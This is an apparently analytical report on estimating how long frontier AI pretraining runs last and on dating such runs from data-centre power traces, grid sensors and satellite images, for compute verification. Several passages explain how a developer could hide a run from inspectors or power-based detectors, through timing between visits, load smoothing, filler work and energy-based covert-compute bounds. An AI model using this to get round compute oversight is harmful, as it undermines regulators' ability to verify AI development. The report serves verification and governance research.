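The obvious weakness of the record is that it includes only what developers chose to disclose. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the pretraining documentation of 41 releases from 17 families of open-weight and open-source models, up to August 2026. Only two releases met their criterion for disclosing how long development took, and only two met their criterion for disclosing the compute used in final training. The criteria are strict, and some developers who failed them had published chip-hours or compute budgets without enough detail. But these developers are relatively open, and the study doesn't cover closed models.

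Disclosure does not reliably improve with time, either. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within model families and found that developers newly met a compute disclosure criterion six times and stopped meeting one ten times. OLMo 2, from one of the most open families, earned credit for disclosing the compute used in final training, but OLMo 3 did not.

The gaps in Epoch AI's table are more serious for frontier models. It has no Anthropic model. Its latest OpenAI entry is GPT-4 and its latest Google language model is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both from 2023. The reports from 2026 come from developers with smaller models.

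It is hard to say which way this biases the durations. Developers like to publicise cheap and fast training, and they have less reason to publicise a run that took eight months because of repeated failures, which would make the recorded durations too short. But the largest developers now have far bigger clusters than anyone had in 2023, so their pretraining runs could be shorter than the older ones. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s at Microsoft's 20% utilisation would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. We can't tell from the record whether developers with such clusters finish early or train a bigger model for the usual three months.

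### A reference range

A reasonable starting estimate for how long an undisclosed frontier model's pretraining took is **a median of 90 elapsed days, with a range of 30 to 180 days** that should contain the true value about 80% of the time.

The estimate draws on 15 language models trained with at least 10²⁴ FLOP: the 12 in Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V3, Beam and Microsoft's base model. Their median training time was 89 days. Twelve took 30 to 180 days, with one at each extreme, and the other three took 21 or 22 days. The six largest models have a median of 93.5 days, so the choice of sample hardly affects the central estimate.

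The range is much wider than the 89 to 104 days spanned by those six runs because six figures are too few to rely on, some are estimates, and the latest is from February 2025. The low end allows for the three-week runs of 2026 and for today's larger clusters. It stays above three weeks because all three of the shortest runs used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The high end matches the longest run in the sample and leaves room for Epoch's trend. If training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since Grok 3, a run ending in late 2026 would take about 165 days.

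The four-in-five figure is a judgement supported by a small, non-random sample. Direct evidence about a particular run, such as a reported start date, should count for more.

Measuring from the first pretraining step to the last RL step adds at least two to five weeks, going by K2-Horizon and Beam, plus any gaps between stages. This estimate is based on two developers and could easily be too small for a company that spends more on RL.

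## The shortest and longest a run is likely to be

Past runs are a poor guide to run lengths on clusters much larger than any in the record, so it helps to work out which lengths are possible and which would make sense. The number of operations a cluster can do in a day sets a minimum. The maximum is looser, at roughly nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would usually do better to wait and start with better chips and methods.

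### The minimum

Rearranging the compute identity gives the time that a run of known size needs:

T = C / (N × F × U)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation in the 16-bit format, would take 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4), or about 2.5 million seconds (29 days). A million H100s would take about 3 days.

| Cluster | 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation | 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% | 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% |
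|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 H100s | 117 days | 234 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 59 days | 293 days |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 5.9 days | 29 days |

The shortest possible run requires the most favourable assumptions. At 60% utilisation, the top of Erben and colleagues' range, 100,000 H100s would need 20 days, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic could cut that to about 10. The 20% column is closer to the utilisation Microsoft AI and Reflection AI achieved.

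An outsider usually doesn't know C for a closed model. The minimum is most useful for checking whether somebody could have crossed a legal threshold between two dates, because C is then the threshold set by law, and the hardware is the only other input to the formula.

Suppose an inspector visits a data centre every 30 days. If a developer uses 25,000 H100s for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, three or four visits will fall during it. With about 98,000 H100s, the developer can start after one visit and finish before the next, so the inspector sees the same chips both times and has no direct evidence of the run. Fitting the run between weekly visits would take about 420,000 H100s, and between daily visits about 2.9 million. The largest site on Epoch AI's list already matches the peak speed of about 1.5 million H100s, so even weekly visits could miss a run of this size. Inspectors would need a record of activity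 between visits, such as logs or power meter readings.

### Limits on splitting a run

Some parts of training have to happen one after another, so adding chips can't shorten every run to an hour, although the formula implies it could.

Each training step processes a batch of tokens and can't begin until the previous step has adjusted the parameters. With more chips, a developer can use larger batches and take fewer steps, because a larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how to adjust the parameters. Beyond the critical batch size, though, the extra precision hardly reduces the number of steps needed.

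The chips also have to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how the resulting delays get worse as a developer splits the work more finely. The work in a matrix multiplication is like the volume of a block, and the data it needs are like the surface. Halving each side of the block leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so each operation needs twice as much data. Eventually the chips spend their time waiting for data. Extra chips still shorten the run then, but ten times as many might make it only about five times as fast.

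The last limit is latency, the delay in starting even a small operation or sending even a small message. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume about 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication. A model with 100 layers needs about 400 matrix multiplications in sequence for every training step, so each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Once a run reaches this limit, extra chips don't make it faster.

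One estimate for a three-month run on H100s is that data movement starts to seriously reduce utilisation at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that latency makes anything above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible. Both limits grow with the square of the run's length, because a larger model needs proportionally more tokens, and so more steps. We can therefore use them to calculate how short a run of a given size could be. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 200 times smaller than the first limit, so it could take about a fourteenth of three months, or 6.5 days, before utilisation starts to suffer seriously. The latency limit gives a minimum of between four and five hours.

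These conversions are rough, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their simple formulas to be off by up to one or two orders of magnitude in compute, or a factor of three to ten in time. Still, the 29 days on 100,000 chips look achievable, while the 3 days on a million may be optimistic unless the chips have a better network than the baseline. With the faster links of Nvidia's SuperPOD systems, they found that latency replaced data movement as the main constraint. By the same conversion, an efficient run could then take as little as half a day, but it would need about six million H100s at 40% utilisation, so developers will run out of chips before they reach that limit.

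The minimum applies to pretraining, and post-training can more than double the total, as it did for Beam.

### Why the best length is 1/g

The argument for a maximum comes from Epoch AI. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline D. The developer buys chips on a start date S and trains until D. The chips on sale improve at a continuous rate g, so a dollar spent at S buys a speed proportional to e^(gS). The number of operations per dollar by the deadline is

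K = H₀ × e^(gS) × (D − S)

where H₀ is the speed that a dollar buys at time zero. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. To find the best start date, differentiate with respect to S:

dK/dS = H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(D − S) − 1]

This is zero when g(D − S) = 1. Since D − S is the length of the run, T, the best length is

T = 1/g

If the planned run length T is greater than 1/g, the derivative is positive and the developer gains by starting later. A short delay improves the chips in proportion to g but shortens the run by a fraction proportional to 1/T, so the gain and the loss balance when T = 1/g.

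In the 2022 analysis, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years. So g is ln 2 / 2.46, or about 0.28 a year, and the best run length is 3.55 years. Nobody plans runs nearly that long, but this figure accounts only for hardware, which is just part of the progress.

Training methods also improve, so a developer who starts later gets more out of each operation. The two growth rates add together. Sevilla and colleagues took their rate for algorithms from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Including this rate shortened the best length to 1.2 years. A budget that grows over time gives a developer another reason to wait, and with all three kinds of growth, the best length was 6.5 months.

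Epoch AI updated the calculation in 2025 with algorithms improving 3× a year and hardware 1.35×. An annual factor becomes a continuous rate when we take its natural logarithm, so

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.099 + 0.300 = 1.399 per year

T = 1 / 1.399 = 0.715 years = 8.6 months

This matches Epoch's published figure, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms, where Epoch's range is 2× to 6× a year. (The rounded inputs don't quite reproduce the top of the interval: 2× for algorithms and 1.25× for hardware, the slow end of each range, give 13.1 months.)

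### A soft ceiling

8.6 months is the best length for a run, not the longest. How well it works as an upper limit depends on how much a developer loses by training for longer.

For a fixed deadline, effective compute per dollar is proportional to T × e^(−gT). With Epoch's 2025 figures, a developer who overshoots the best length by a few months loses little, since a 12-month run still gets 94% of the maximum. A 17-month run, twice the best length, gets 74%, and the figure falls to half at about 23 months.

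Runs shorter than the optimum also do fairly well. A three-month run gets about 67% of the maximum effective compute, which makes it less surprising that the largest recorded runs have clustered around three months. Starting more than five months earlier, with the same deadline, would have given developers about 50% more effective compute for the same money, but it would have committed their chips to one model for nearly three times as long.

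### Testing the argument

Several of the model's assumptions are plainly false. What matters for a ceiling is whether correcting them makes the best run longer or shorter.

Renting favors shorter runs, because a developer who can rent any number of chips for any period should wait until just before the deadline and then rent an enormous cluster. The length of the run would then depend on the technical limits on splitting it across chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't apply to a developer who rents a small fraction of the available capacity, but they set that case aside because they were interested in the largest models. Owning chips has a similar effect, though. The developer still has the chips when the run ends, so buying them shortly before the deadline is much less wasteful than the model implies.

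Uncertainty and pressure to release probably shorten runs too. A developer who isn't sure what chips or methods are coming has reason not to commit a cluster for a year. These factors don't undermine 8.6 months as a ceiling, but they make it a bad prediction of a typical run's length.

Upgrades during a run are harder to account for because they can lengthen it. A developer can save a checkpoint and resume on a larger or newer cluster. If it receives money steadily and spends it immediately on new chips, it need not delay the start to get a bigger budget. Sevilla and colleagues show that budget growth then drops out of the simple formula, leaving the 3.55 years for hardware alone. Epoch AI left budgets out of its 2025 update for the same reason. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added the case where the budget grows and the developer adds chips during the run but keeps its original training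 method. This gives 10.2 months, using the 2022 growth rates.

It is less clear that methods stay fixed during a run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and a developer can switch to better data partway through a run, as in mid-training. If, for illustration, half of the algorithmic rate comes from improvements that a developer can adopt at any time, and so give no reason to delay, then g is 0.549 + 0.300 = 0.849 and the best length rises to 14 months. This somewhat overstates the effect, since the earlier part of the run still used the worse data, but it is a serious objection to treating nine months as a firm limit.

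A developer can also start a new run from an old checkpoint. In the original argument, a late run beats a separate early run because it has better chips and methods. If the late run can start from the early run's parameters, the early work isn't wasted and the argument is much weaker.

The argument also depends on a fixed deadline, but developers often release a model when it is ready and may be happy to wait for a better one. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so the company with the largest model in any given quarter will tend to be the one whose run was closest to the best length. This works if the companies have similar budgets. But by the formula above, a company that trains for twice the best length needs only about 36% more money to match a perfectly timed rival, and AI companies' budgets differ by much more than that.

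### What developers have actually done

The data don't support the idea that developers choose a run's length this way, timing it to get the newest hardware. A 2023 test of the model used 95 past training runs, the longest of which took six months. That was consistent with every version of the ceiling except the shortest, which by then was 5.4 months. But the developers had used chips that were on average two and a half years old, and so got roughly half the performance per dollar of the best available. The chips used in the largest runs were, if anything, older.

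New chips also arrive every year or two rather than continuously. Most runs are so short that starting later, with the same deadline, wouldn't have given the developer a better chip. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they didn't plan around future hardware because they couldn't predict it well enough. According to the test, the model was almost certainly wrong about how developers had made their decisions, but its ceilings were still plausible.

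Sevilla has since defended the ceiling, but not the description of how developers behave. As he understands it, they mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. He still expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

The model is a reason to doubt a claim that a commercial developer spent 18 months on one pretraining run, but it is almost no help in deciding whether a run took two months or five. No run in the test exceeded six months, but this doesn't confirm the model, since release pressure alone could explain it.

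### If progress is now faster

The 3× figure for algorithms may be out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI assistance explained much of the speedup.

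The estimate is loose enough that METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

Epoch AI's newer essay on algorithmic progress gives a separate reason to consider higher rates. Its author's best guess is that progress, counting post-training, is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The table keeps hardware progress at 1.35× a year and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

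| Assumption about algorithms | Annual factor | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the newer Epoch AI interval | 2× | 12.1 months |
| Epoch AI's 2025 update | 3× | 8.6 months |
| 2025 rate, 1.3 times as fast | 4.2× | 6.9 months |
| 2025 rate, twice as fast | 9× | 4.8 months |
| Newer Epoch AI best guess | 10× | 4.6 months |
| 2025 rate, three times as fast | 27× | 3.3 months |
| High end of the newer Epoch AI interval | 50× | 2.8 months |

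"Twice as fast" here means doubling the continuous rate, so 3× a year becomes 3², or 9×. This only illustrates how sensitive the ceiling is to this rate. METR measured how quickly one company's models improved, not how quickly the compute needed for a given result fell. If much of the improvement came from post-training, it wouldn't make a base model obsolete, since a developer can apply new post-training to an old base. A developer has reason to postpone pretraining only for progress that it must adopt at the start.

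A best length of 4.8 months, or about 146 days, is only a weak reason to lower the 180-day top of the reference range from past runs. The curve is so flat near its peak that a 180-day run would still get 98% of the best possible result. At three times the 2025 rate, the same run would get 82%, and developers might start to care about the loss.

### Who can ignore the ceiling

The ceiling applies when a developer with access to improving chips and methods plans a single run for efficiency. In a chain of runs, it applies at most to each run separately, so a developer could train the same parameters for six months in each of three successive years without approaching it.

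A developer who cannot buy newer chips, perhaps because of export controls, has less reason to wait. If its hardware stays the same while algorithms improve 3× a year, the best run length rises to 10.9 months. If it also has no access to new methods, g is zero and there is no ceiling on run length.

A developer trying to hide a run may accept lower efficiency to avoid building a large, visible data centre. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 7 megawatts at full load and would need 585 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is more than twice Epoch's ceiling, yet by the same formula the developer would get about 65% of the effective compute that the money could have bought with perfect timing.

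## How training shows in a data centre's electric load

An observer metering a data centre's power supply could date the start and end of a pretraining run to within about half an hour, if the method works as well at a real site as it has in simulations. The thousands of chips training a model alternate between computing and exchanging results, often about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Inference seldom has such a steady rhythm, so an observer with a fast enough meter can look for when this rhythm starts and stops.

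### Why power rises and falls during training

In each training step, every chip processes its own share of the batch, and then the chips exchange results. Computing draws more power than exchanging data. Because the chips work in near lockstep, their swings in power use add together instead of cancelling out.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, describe this load with a two-phase model, which Kimpson and colleagues adapted to test their detector. Without its random variations, the model is

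P = P₀ + P_peak while the chips compute

P = P₀ + 0.7 × P_peak while they exchange results

P₀ is the constant overhead and P_peak is the most power that the training itself draws. Computing takes 55–80% of each cycle, and the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Kimpson and colleagues assume that P₀ is 250 watts per chip and P_peak is 850 watts, so total power falls from 1,100 to 845 watts, or by 23%. With the same 23% drop, the 25,000 H100s in the earlier example would swing between about 34 and 26 megawatts.

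Real swings may be larger or smaller. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply for AI racks, an H100's power can drop by 80% when it pauses computing to communicate. But developers try to make chips compute and communicate at the same time, and power dips only when computing has to wait for communication.

The rate at which the cycle repeats, called its cadence, depends on how much work there is in a step:

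time per step ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens per batch ÷ cluster speed

The time between swings varies, so "about once a second" is only a rough figure. If the 25,000 H100s train a model with 200 billion active parameters at 40% utilisation, a step takes about one second with batches of 8 million tokens and about four seconds with batches of 32 million. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of production jobs on H100s whose swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds.

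Saving a checkpoint causes a longer dip. For *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded power every tenth of a second while groups of four GPUs fine-tuned models. Computing largely stopped during each save, and power fell to near the level of chips that are active but doing little work. At large clusters, the drop is steep and lasts for tens of seconds, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

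Power draw is usually less regular during inference than during training because requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. The software keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones, which spreads the fluctuations over many frequencies. But when Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests started together and finished at similar times, so the power pattern repeated. Steady serving lacked the regular drop to near idle that checkpoints cause in training.

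A meter that records power once a minute misses the cadence but still captures the overall level. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) found that a server with eight H100s drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and typically 7.92 kilowatts while training a model based on Llama 2. A once-a-minute meter could show when a cluster went from idle to busy, but not whether the chips were training a model or serving one.

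### Following a rhythm that drifts

Measuring the power at each frequency and looking for a peak works badly for finding a cadence over long periods, because the cadence drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting frequency. It works on five minutes of meter readings at a time:

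1. The software cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame. The resulting map of time against frequency is a spectrogram. The software keeps the part between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz), which contains 23 narrow frequency bands.
2. It divides each value by the median value in the same frame and takes the logarithm. This step, normalisation, prevents a general rise in fluctuations from looking like a cadence. A band with 20 times the median strength scores about 3, and a band at the median scores 0.
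3. It looks for the path through the frames with the highest total score, subtracting one point for every band that the path moves up or down between frames. The path can follow a strong cadence as it drifts, but can't gain much by jumping between random peaks.
4. It divides the path's total by the number of frames and reports training if the result exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, the score of the best path is

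V = (1/N) × max [Σ L − Σ |change in band|]

where N is the number of frames and L is the normalised value at each point on the path. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold by running the detector on simulated sites whose main job was inference, and choosing a value that only 1% of those windows exceeded. It came to about 0.91. One inference window that they show as an example scored 0.73.

The tracker detected every window that contained a large training run when the cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them even in an extreme case with a drift of 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz. The main run used 90% of the site's computing power in these tests, but the tracker still detected every run when that share fell to 20%.

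The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because at one cycle a second each reading covers a whole cycle and the ups and downs cancel out. At two readings a second, cadences above one cycle a second showed up only because the simulated meter had no filter to remove them. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

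Some existing equipment falls short of this. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GB200s. The power supplies in its racks average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value only every few seconds. A metered observer would probably need to install a purpose-built instrument.

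All the tracker's results come from simulated power traces. The model of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. The 1% false-alarm rate is approximate because they calculated it from 200 inference windows, at most two of which passed the threshold. The true rate could easily be two or three times as high.

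### From detections to dates

No published study has used such a detector to estimate when a whole training run started and ended. The calculations here apply the simulated rates to that problem, with 96% of training windows detected and a 1% false alarm rate, and assume that errors in different windows are independent.

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms a day, or around 260 in 90 days. Treating the first alarm as the start of a run would therefore almost always give the wrong date.

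One remedy is to require several detections in a row. Three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in ten years. A real run would take 16 minutes on average to produce three in a row, but the observer can then backdate the start to the first detection, which is usually accurate to within a few minutes.

The end needs a stricter rule because the detector misses some windows during training. If three clear windows in a row counted as the end, a 90-day run would appear to end once or twice while still going. Requiring five in a row, or 25 minutes, reduces the chance of a false ending in 90 days to about 1 in 400.

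In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a similar rule on one real Nvidia H200 chip, using five-second windows. An alarm started when three of the last five windows looked different from the permitted work and ended after five normal windows in a row. The monitor caught all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson had placed among periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This experiment is the closest thing to a practical test of dating a training run, but it used a very small model and did not measure how accurately the alarms marked the end of training.

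A change-point test is more flexible because it adds up evidence and doesn't need an unbroken row of detections. After each window, the observer updates a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + w)

The weight w is ln(0.96/0.01), or +4.6, if the detector reports training and ln(0.04/0.99), or −3.2, if it doesn't. The total stays near zero during inference and climbs quickly once training begins. With an alarm threshold of 13.9, there is on average at most one false alarm in about ten years. Four detections in a row are enough to pass the threshold, so the delay is about 20 minutes. The best estimate of the start is the last time the total was zero. To find the end, the observer resets the total and reverses the signs, and five windows without a detection then trigger the alarm.

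The two methods perform about equally on a strong signal, but the change-point test is better on a weak one. Suppose the detector catches only 30% of the windows during a run, perhaps because the site is noisy. Waiting for three detections in a row would take more than four hours on average. A change-point test weighted for a 30% detection rate would take about an hour and a half, with a similar rate of false alarms.

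In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to simulated power data with one reading a second. They looked for episodes, lasting only seconds, when several data centres' loads moved together. The average detection delay was 1.8 seconds, but the test caught only 5 of the 13 episodes, since most of the others were too short and weak for the total to reach the threshold. Training runs last for months, which gives the total enough time to reach it.

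Kimpson and colleagues combine windows in another way to decide whether a site trained at all during a day. They convert each window's score into a number that tends to be above 1 during training, multiply these numbers together, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. At the start of monitoring, two very clear training windows can be enough. But during inference the product typically shrinks by about 18% a window, and it can keep shrinking indefinitely. At that rate, a run that began after 30 days of inference would take about 39 hours to trigger the alarm, even if every window showed training clearly. The method keeps false alarms rare however long monitoring lasts, but it dates late-starting runs poorly. The change-point total avoids this delay because it can't go below zero.

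The weakest assumption in these calculations is that false alarms are independent. A cooling system or power controller whose load cycles like a training run's could cause false alarms for hours, so requiring more consecutive detections would hardly help. An observer would need to learn a site's normal load patterns before relying on any of these rules.

If the method does work, the error in T becomes tiny. Half an hour is 0.02% of a 90-day run.

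### Telling a pause from an end, and one run from the next

The cadence stops when a run breaks down, is deliberately paused or ends, and these initially look the same. Most breakdowns are short. The median recovery in Reflection AI's log took under ten minutes, so many breakdowns would affect only a window or two. Longer gaps are ambiguous because a developer can keep a checkpoint indefinitely and resume from it.

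An end date inferred from electric load is always provisional. Meter data can show, for example, that a site has had no sign of training since 3 May, but not that the run is over. A practical rule would be to treat periods of training less than a day apart as one run if the load returns to the same cadence, and to report longer gaps separately so that readers can apply their own definition of a run. Subtracting the gaps from the total duration also gives a rough figure for active training time.

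Cadence also helps separate one run from the next, because a new model usually has a different size, batch size or arrangement across the chips, which changes the time per step. The table shows what a meter would probably record in several common cases.

| Event | Likely record | What an observer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown and restart from a checkpoint | A gap, then the same cadence | Probably the same run |
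| Rollback to an earlier checkpoint | A gap, then the same cadence | Probably the same run, with no sign of the discarded work |
| Fresh start from random parameters | A gap, then the same cadence | Easy to mistake for a restart |
| Larger batch partway through | A slower cadence after little or no gap | Easy to mistake for a new run |
| A different model on the same chips | A gap, then usually a new cadence | Probably a new run |

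The fresh start is the hardest case, because it begins a new run under the rule of following the parameters but doesn't show in the power trace. Matching cadences are also fairly weak evidence that two periods of training belong to the same run. If cadences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, as in the simulations, two unrelated runs will fall in the same or neighbouring frequency bands nearly one time in five.

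A research site may run many training jobs that never lead to a release. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that development work, rather than the final runs, used 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models. An observer who dates every period of training correctly still has to work out which one produced the model. A long period with one dominant cadence is the best candidate, though this rests on a guess about how developers work.

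### Measurements on real chips

Experiments on real hardware have shown that power draw differs between training and inference, but the measurements were taken much closer to the chips than a site's supply cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the supply of one H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a noticeable drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's parameters.

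Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into the chips, which report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest of the workloads designed to fool it. Reading the sensors adds almost no overhead, but a site's operator controls the software that reports the readings, so an outside observer would need protection against false ones.

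An experiment on two older Nvidia V100 chips estimated the number of operations from power readings. The median error was 10.4% on workloads that the estimator had not seen before, and about 25% on workloads designed to mislead it. The software also identified when each job started and ended, using two consecutive readings above 5% utilisation for the start and three below it for the end. A simple rule like this is enough when the chip is otherwise idle and the observer has access to its sensors.

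None of this shows that a meter outside the building could detect the cadence of a large run on thousands of chips. A single chip can't produce the main signal, which comes from chips waiting for one another. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power draw of one A100 by only about 0.4%. They plan to measure training on multiple GPUs with an external meter, which would test the method much more directly.

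### When the cadence disappears or misleads

The most serious practical problem is that data centre operators have good reasons to remove the swings, because large, rapid changes in load can damage electrical equipment and disturb the grid. At Meta's 150-megawatt site, engineers added software that gives chips meaningless calculations to do when they would otherwise draw less power. This filler work removed the training pulses from the site's load and slowed training by less than 3%, according to Ardestani and colleagues. Power hardware can have a similar effect. The system in *EasyRider* spreads each swing over 30 seconds or more.

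A meter placed between the chips and the smoothing hardware would still detect the cadence of training. It wouldn't if the chips run filler work, because the chips themselves then draw steady power. The site's overall load may still rise when training begins and fall when it ends, but many other jobs could cause the same change.

Smoothing doesn't always hide the training signal. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an electrical path that suppressed a range of frequencies near the cadence. Removing half the signal at the centre of that range made almost no difference to detection, and removing 90–100% of it roughly halved detection in the worst positions. But they did not simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, and Meta's result suggests that near-complete smoothing is cheap enough for ordinary use. If it becomes standard at large sites, it may be impossible to date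 training there using a meter outside the building.

Other loads can have a training-like cycle. In simulations, the detection software almost always mistook three such loads for training: a repetitive non-AI program, a cycling power controller, and inference requests sent at regular intervals. On a real A100, the chip's power management produced a fluctuation at 0.31–0.45 Hz, which is within the range the tracker searches. Gravitational-wave researchers deal with similar interference by listing the known frequencies of their equipment and ignoring signals that match. Making such a list for a data centre would require access to the site, and ignoring the listed frequencies would also hide any training that cycles at them.

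A very large batch could also make an ordinary run's steps too long for the search range. The tracker covers cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, which excludes the four-second step in the earlier example. An observer can extend the range, but this requires longer frames and makes the dates slightly less precise.

An operator who wants to conceal training can weaken the signal, at a cost in computing or learning efficiency.

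### Reinforcement learning

RL is probably much harder to date from power data than pretraining. Each cycle generates answers, which is much the same work as inference, then trains the model on them and copies the new parameters to the chips that generate the next set. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) measured these phases on H100s and GB200s and found that they differ in power. The length of each cycle also varies with the length of the answers.

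Generation takes up most of the time in RL. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a share of 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a programming model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The chips that finish first have to wait for the longest answer. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, a 16,000-token answer takes more than five minutes, so a single cycle could last longer than the tracker's window.

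The load also depends on how the cluster divides generation and training. If the same chips alternate between the two, the load might rise and fall slowly and irregularly. If separate groups of chips do the two jobs at the same time, their loads overlap. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that for Olmo 3, the generating chips drew about 600 watts each, while the training chips drew only 130–220 because they spent much of their time waiting for new answers. A meter on the whole site would then record mostly the load from generation, with a smaller contribution from training.

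Nobody appears to have tested a site-level detector on RL. With current methods, an observer might date pretraining accurately but mistake the RL stage for inference. For Reflection AI's Beam, the observer would then miss about four weeks of training that followed about three weeks of pretraining. RL may also use most of the energy in post-training. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure that turning an Olmo 3 base model into a reasoning model takes 17 times as much energy as making its ordinary instruction-following version, largely because of generation.

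### Why energy doesn't settle the amount of computing

Calculating a run's compute from its total energy doesn't require the run's dates, but it does require the energy per operation, which varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values the chip multiplies. Sharma and colleagues cut GPU energy for the same amount of RL training by up to 28% just by lowering clock speeds, with almost no slowdown in training.

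Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a power trace could fail to rule out, using measurements from A100s. The energy used over a period is

E = r × C + E₀

where r is the average energy per operation, C is the number of operations and E₀ is the overhead. The observer measures E but knows r and E₀ only within a range, so many values of C are possible. In the worst case, the hidden computing could equal 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the number format that the operator declared. (The figure can exceed 1 because a chip may run faster in another format.) With the most favourable restrictions, including the ability to re-run the declared work, it fell to 0.059.

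The V100 experiment's estimate was much more accurate than the worst case because the experimenter calibrated the estimator on similar jobs running on the same chips. An outside observer of a secretive site has no such calibration, so power readings are more useful to them for finding T than for finding C.

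## What grid sensors and satellites can date

Electricity grid sensors and satellite images can help an outside observer estimate when a data centre was operating. Sensors near a site can detect power fluctuations as slow as those caused by training, so in principle they could date the start and end of a pretraining run, but electricity companies hold the recordings. Satellite images are sold publicly. They show roughly when a building began operating, and therefore the earliest a run could have started there, but they rarely show when a run ended.

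### Sensors on the grid

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) is a grid sensor that reports voltage and current, typically 30, 60 or 120 times a second, with a precise time for each reading. Electricity companies use PMUs to watch for slow swings in power that could destabilise the network.

Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, found in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* that phasor measurement units (PMUs) near AI data centres capture slow oscillations very well but can badly understate fast ones. A PMU that reports 30 times a second can't correctly show oscillations faster than 15 cycles a second (15 Hz), and these may appear in its readings at a false, lower frequency. PMUs also contain filters that weaken fast oscillations, so raising the reporting rate only partly solves the problem.

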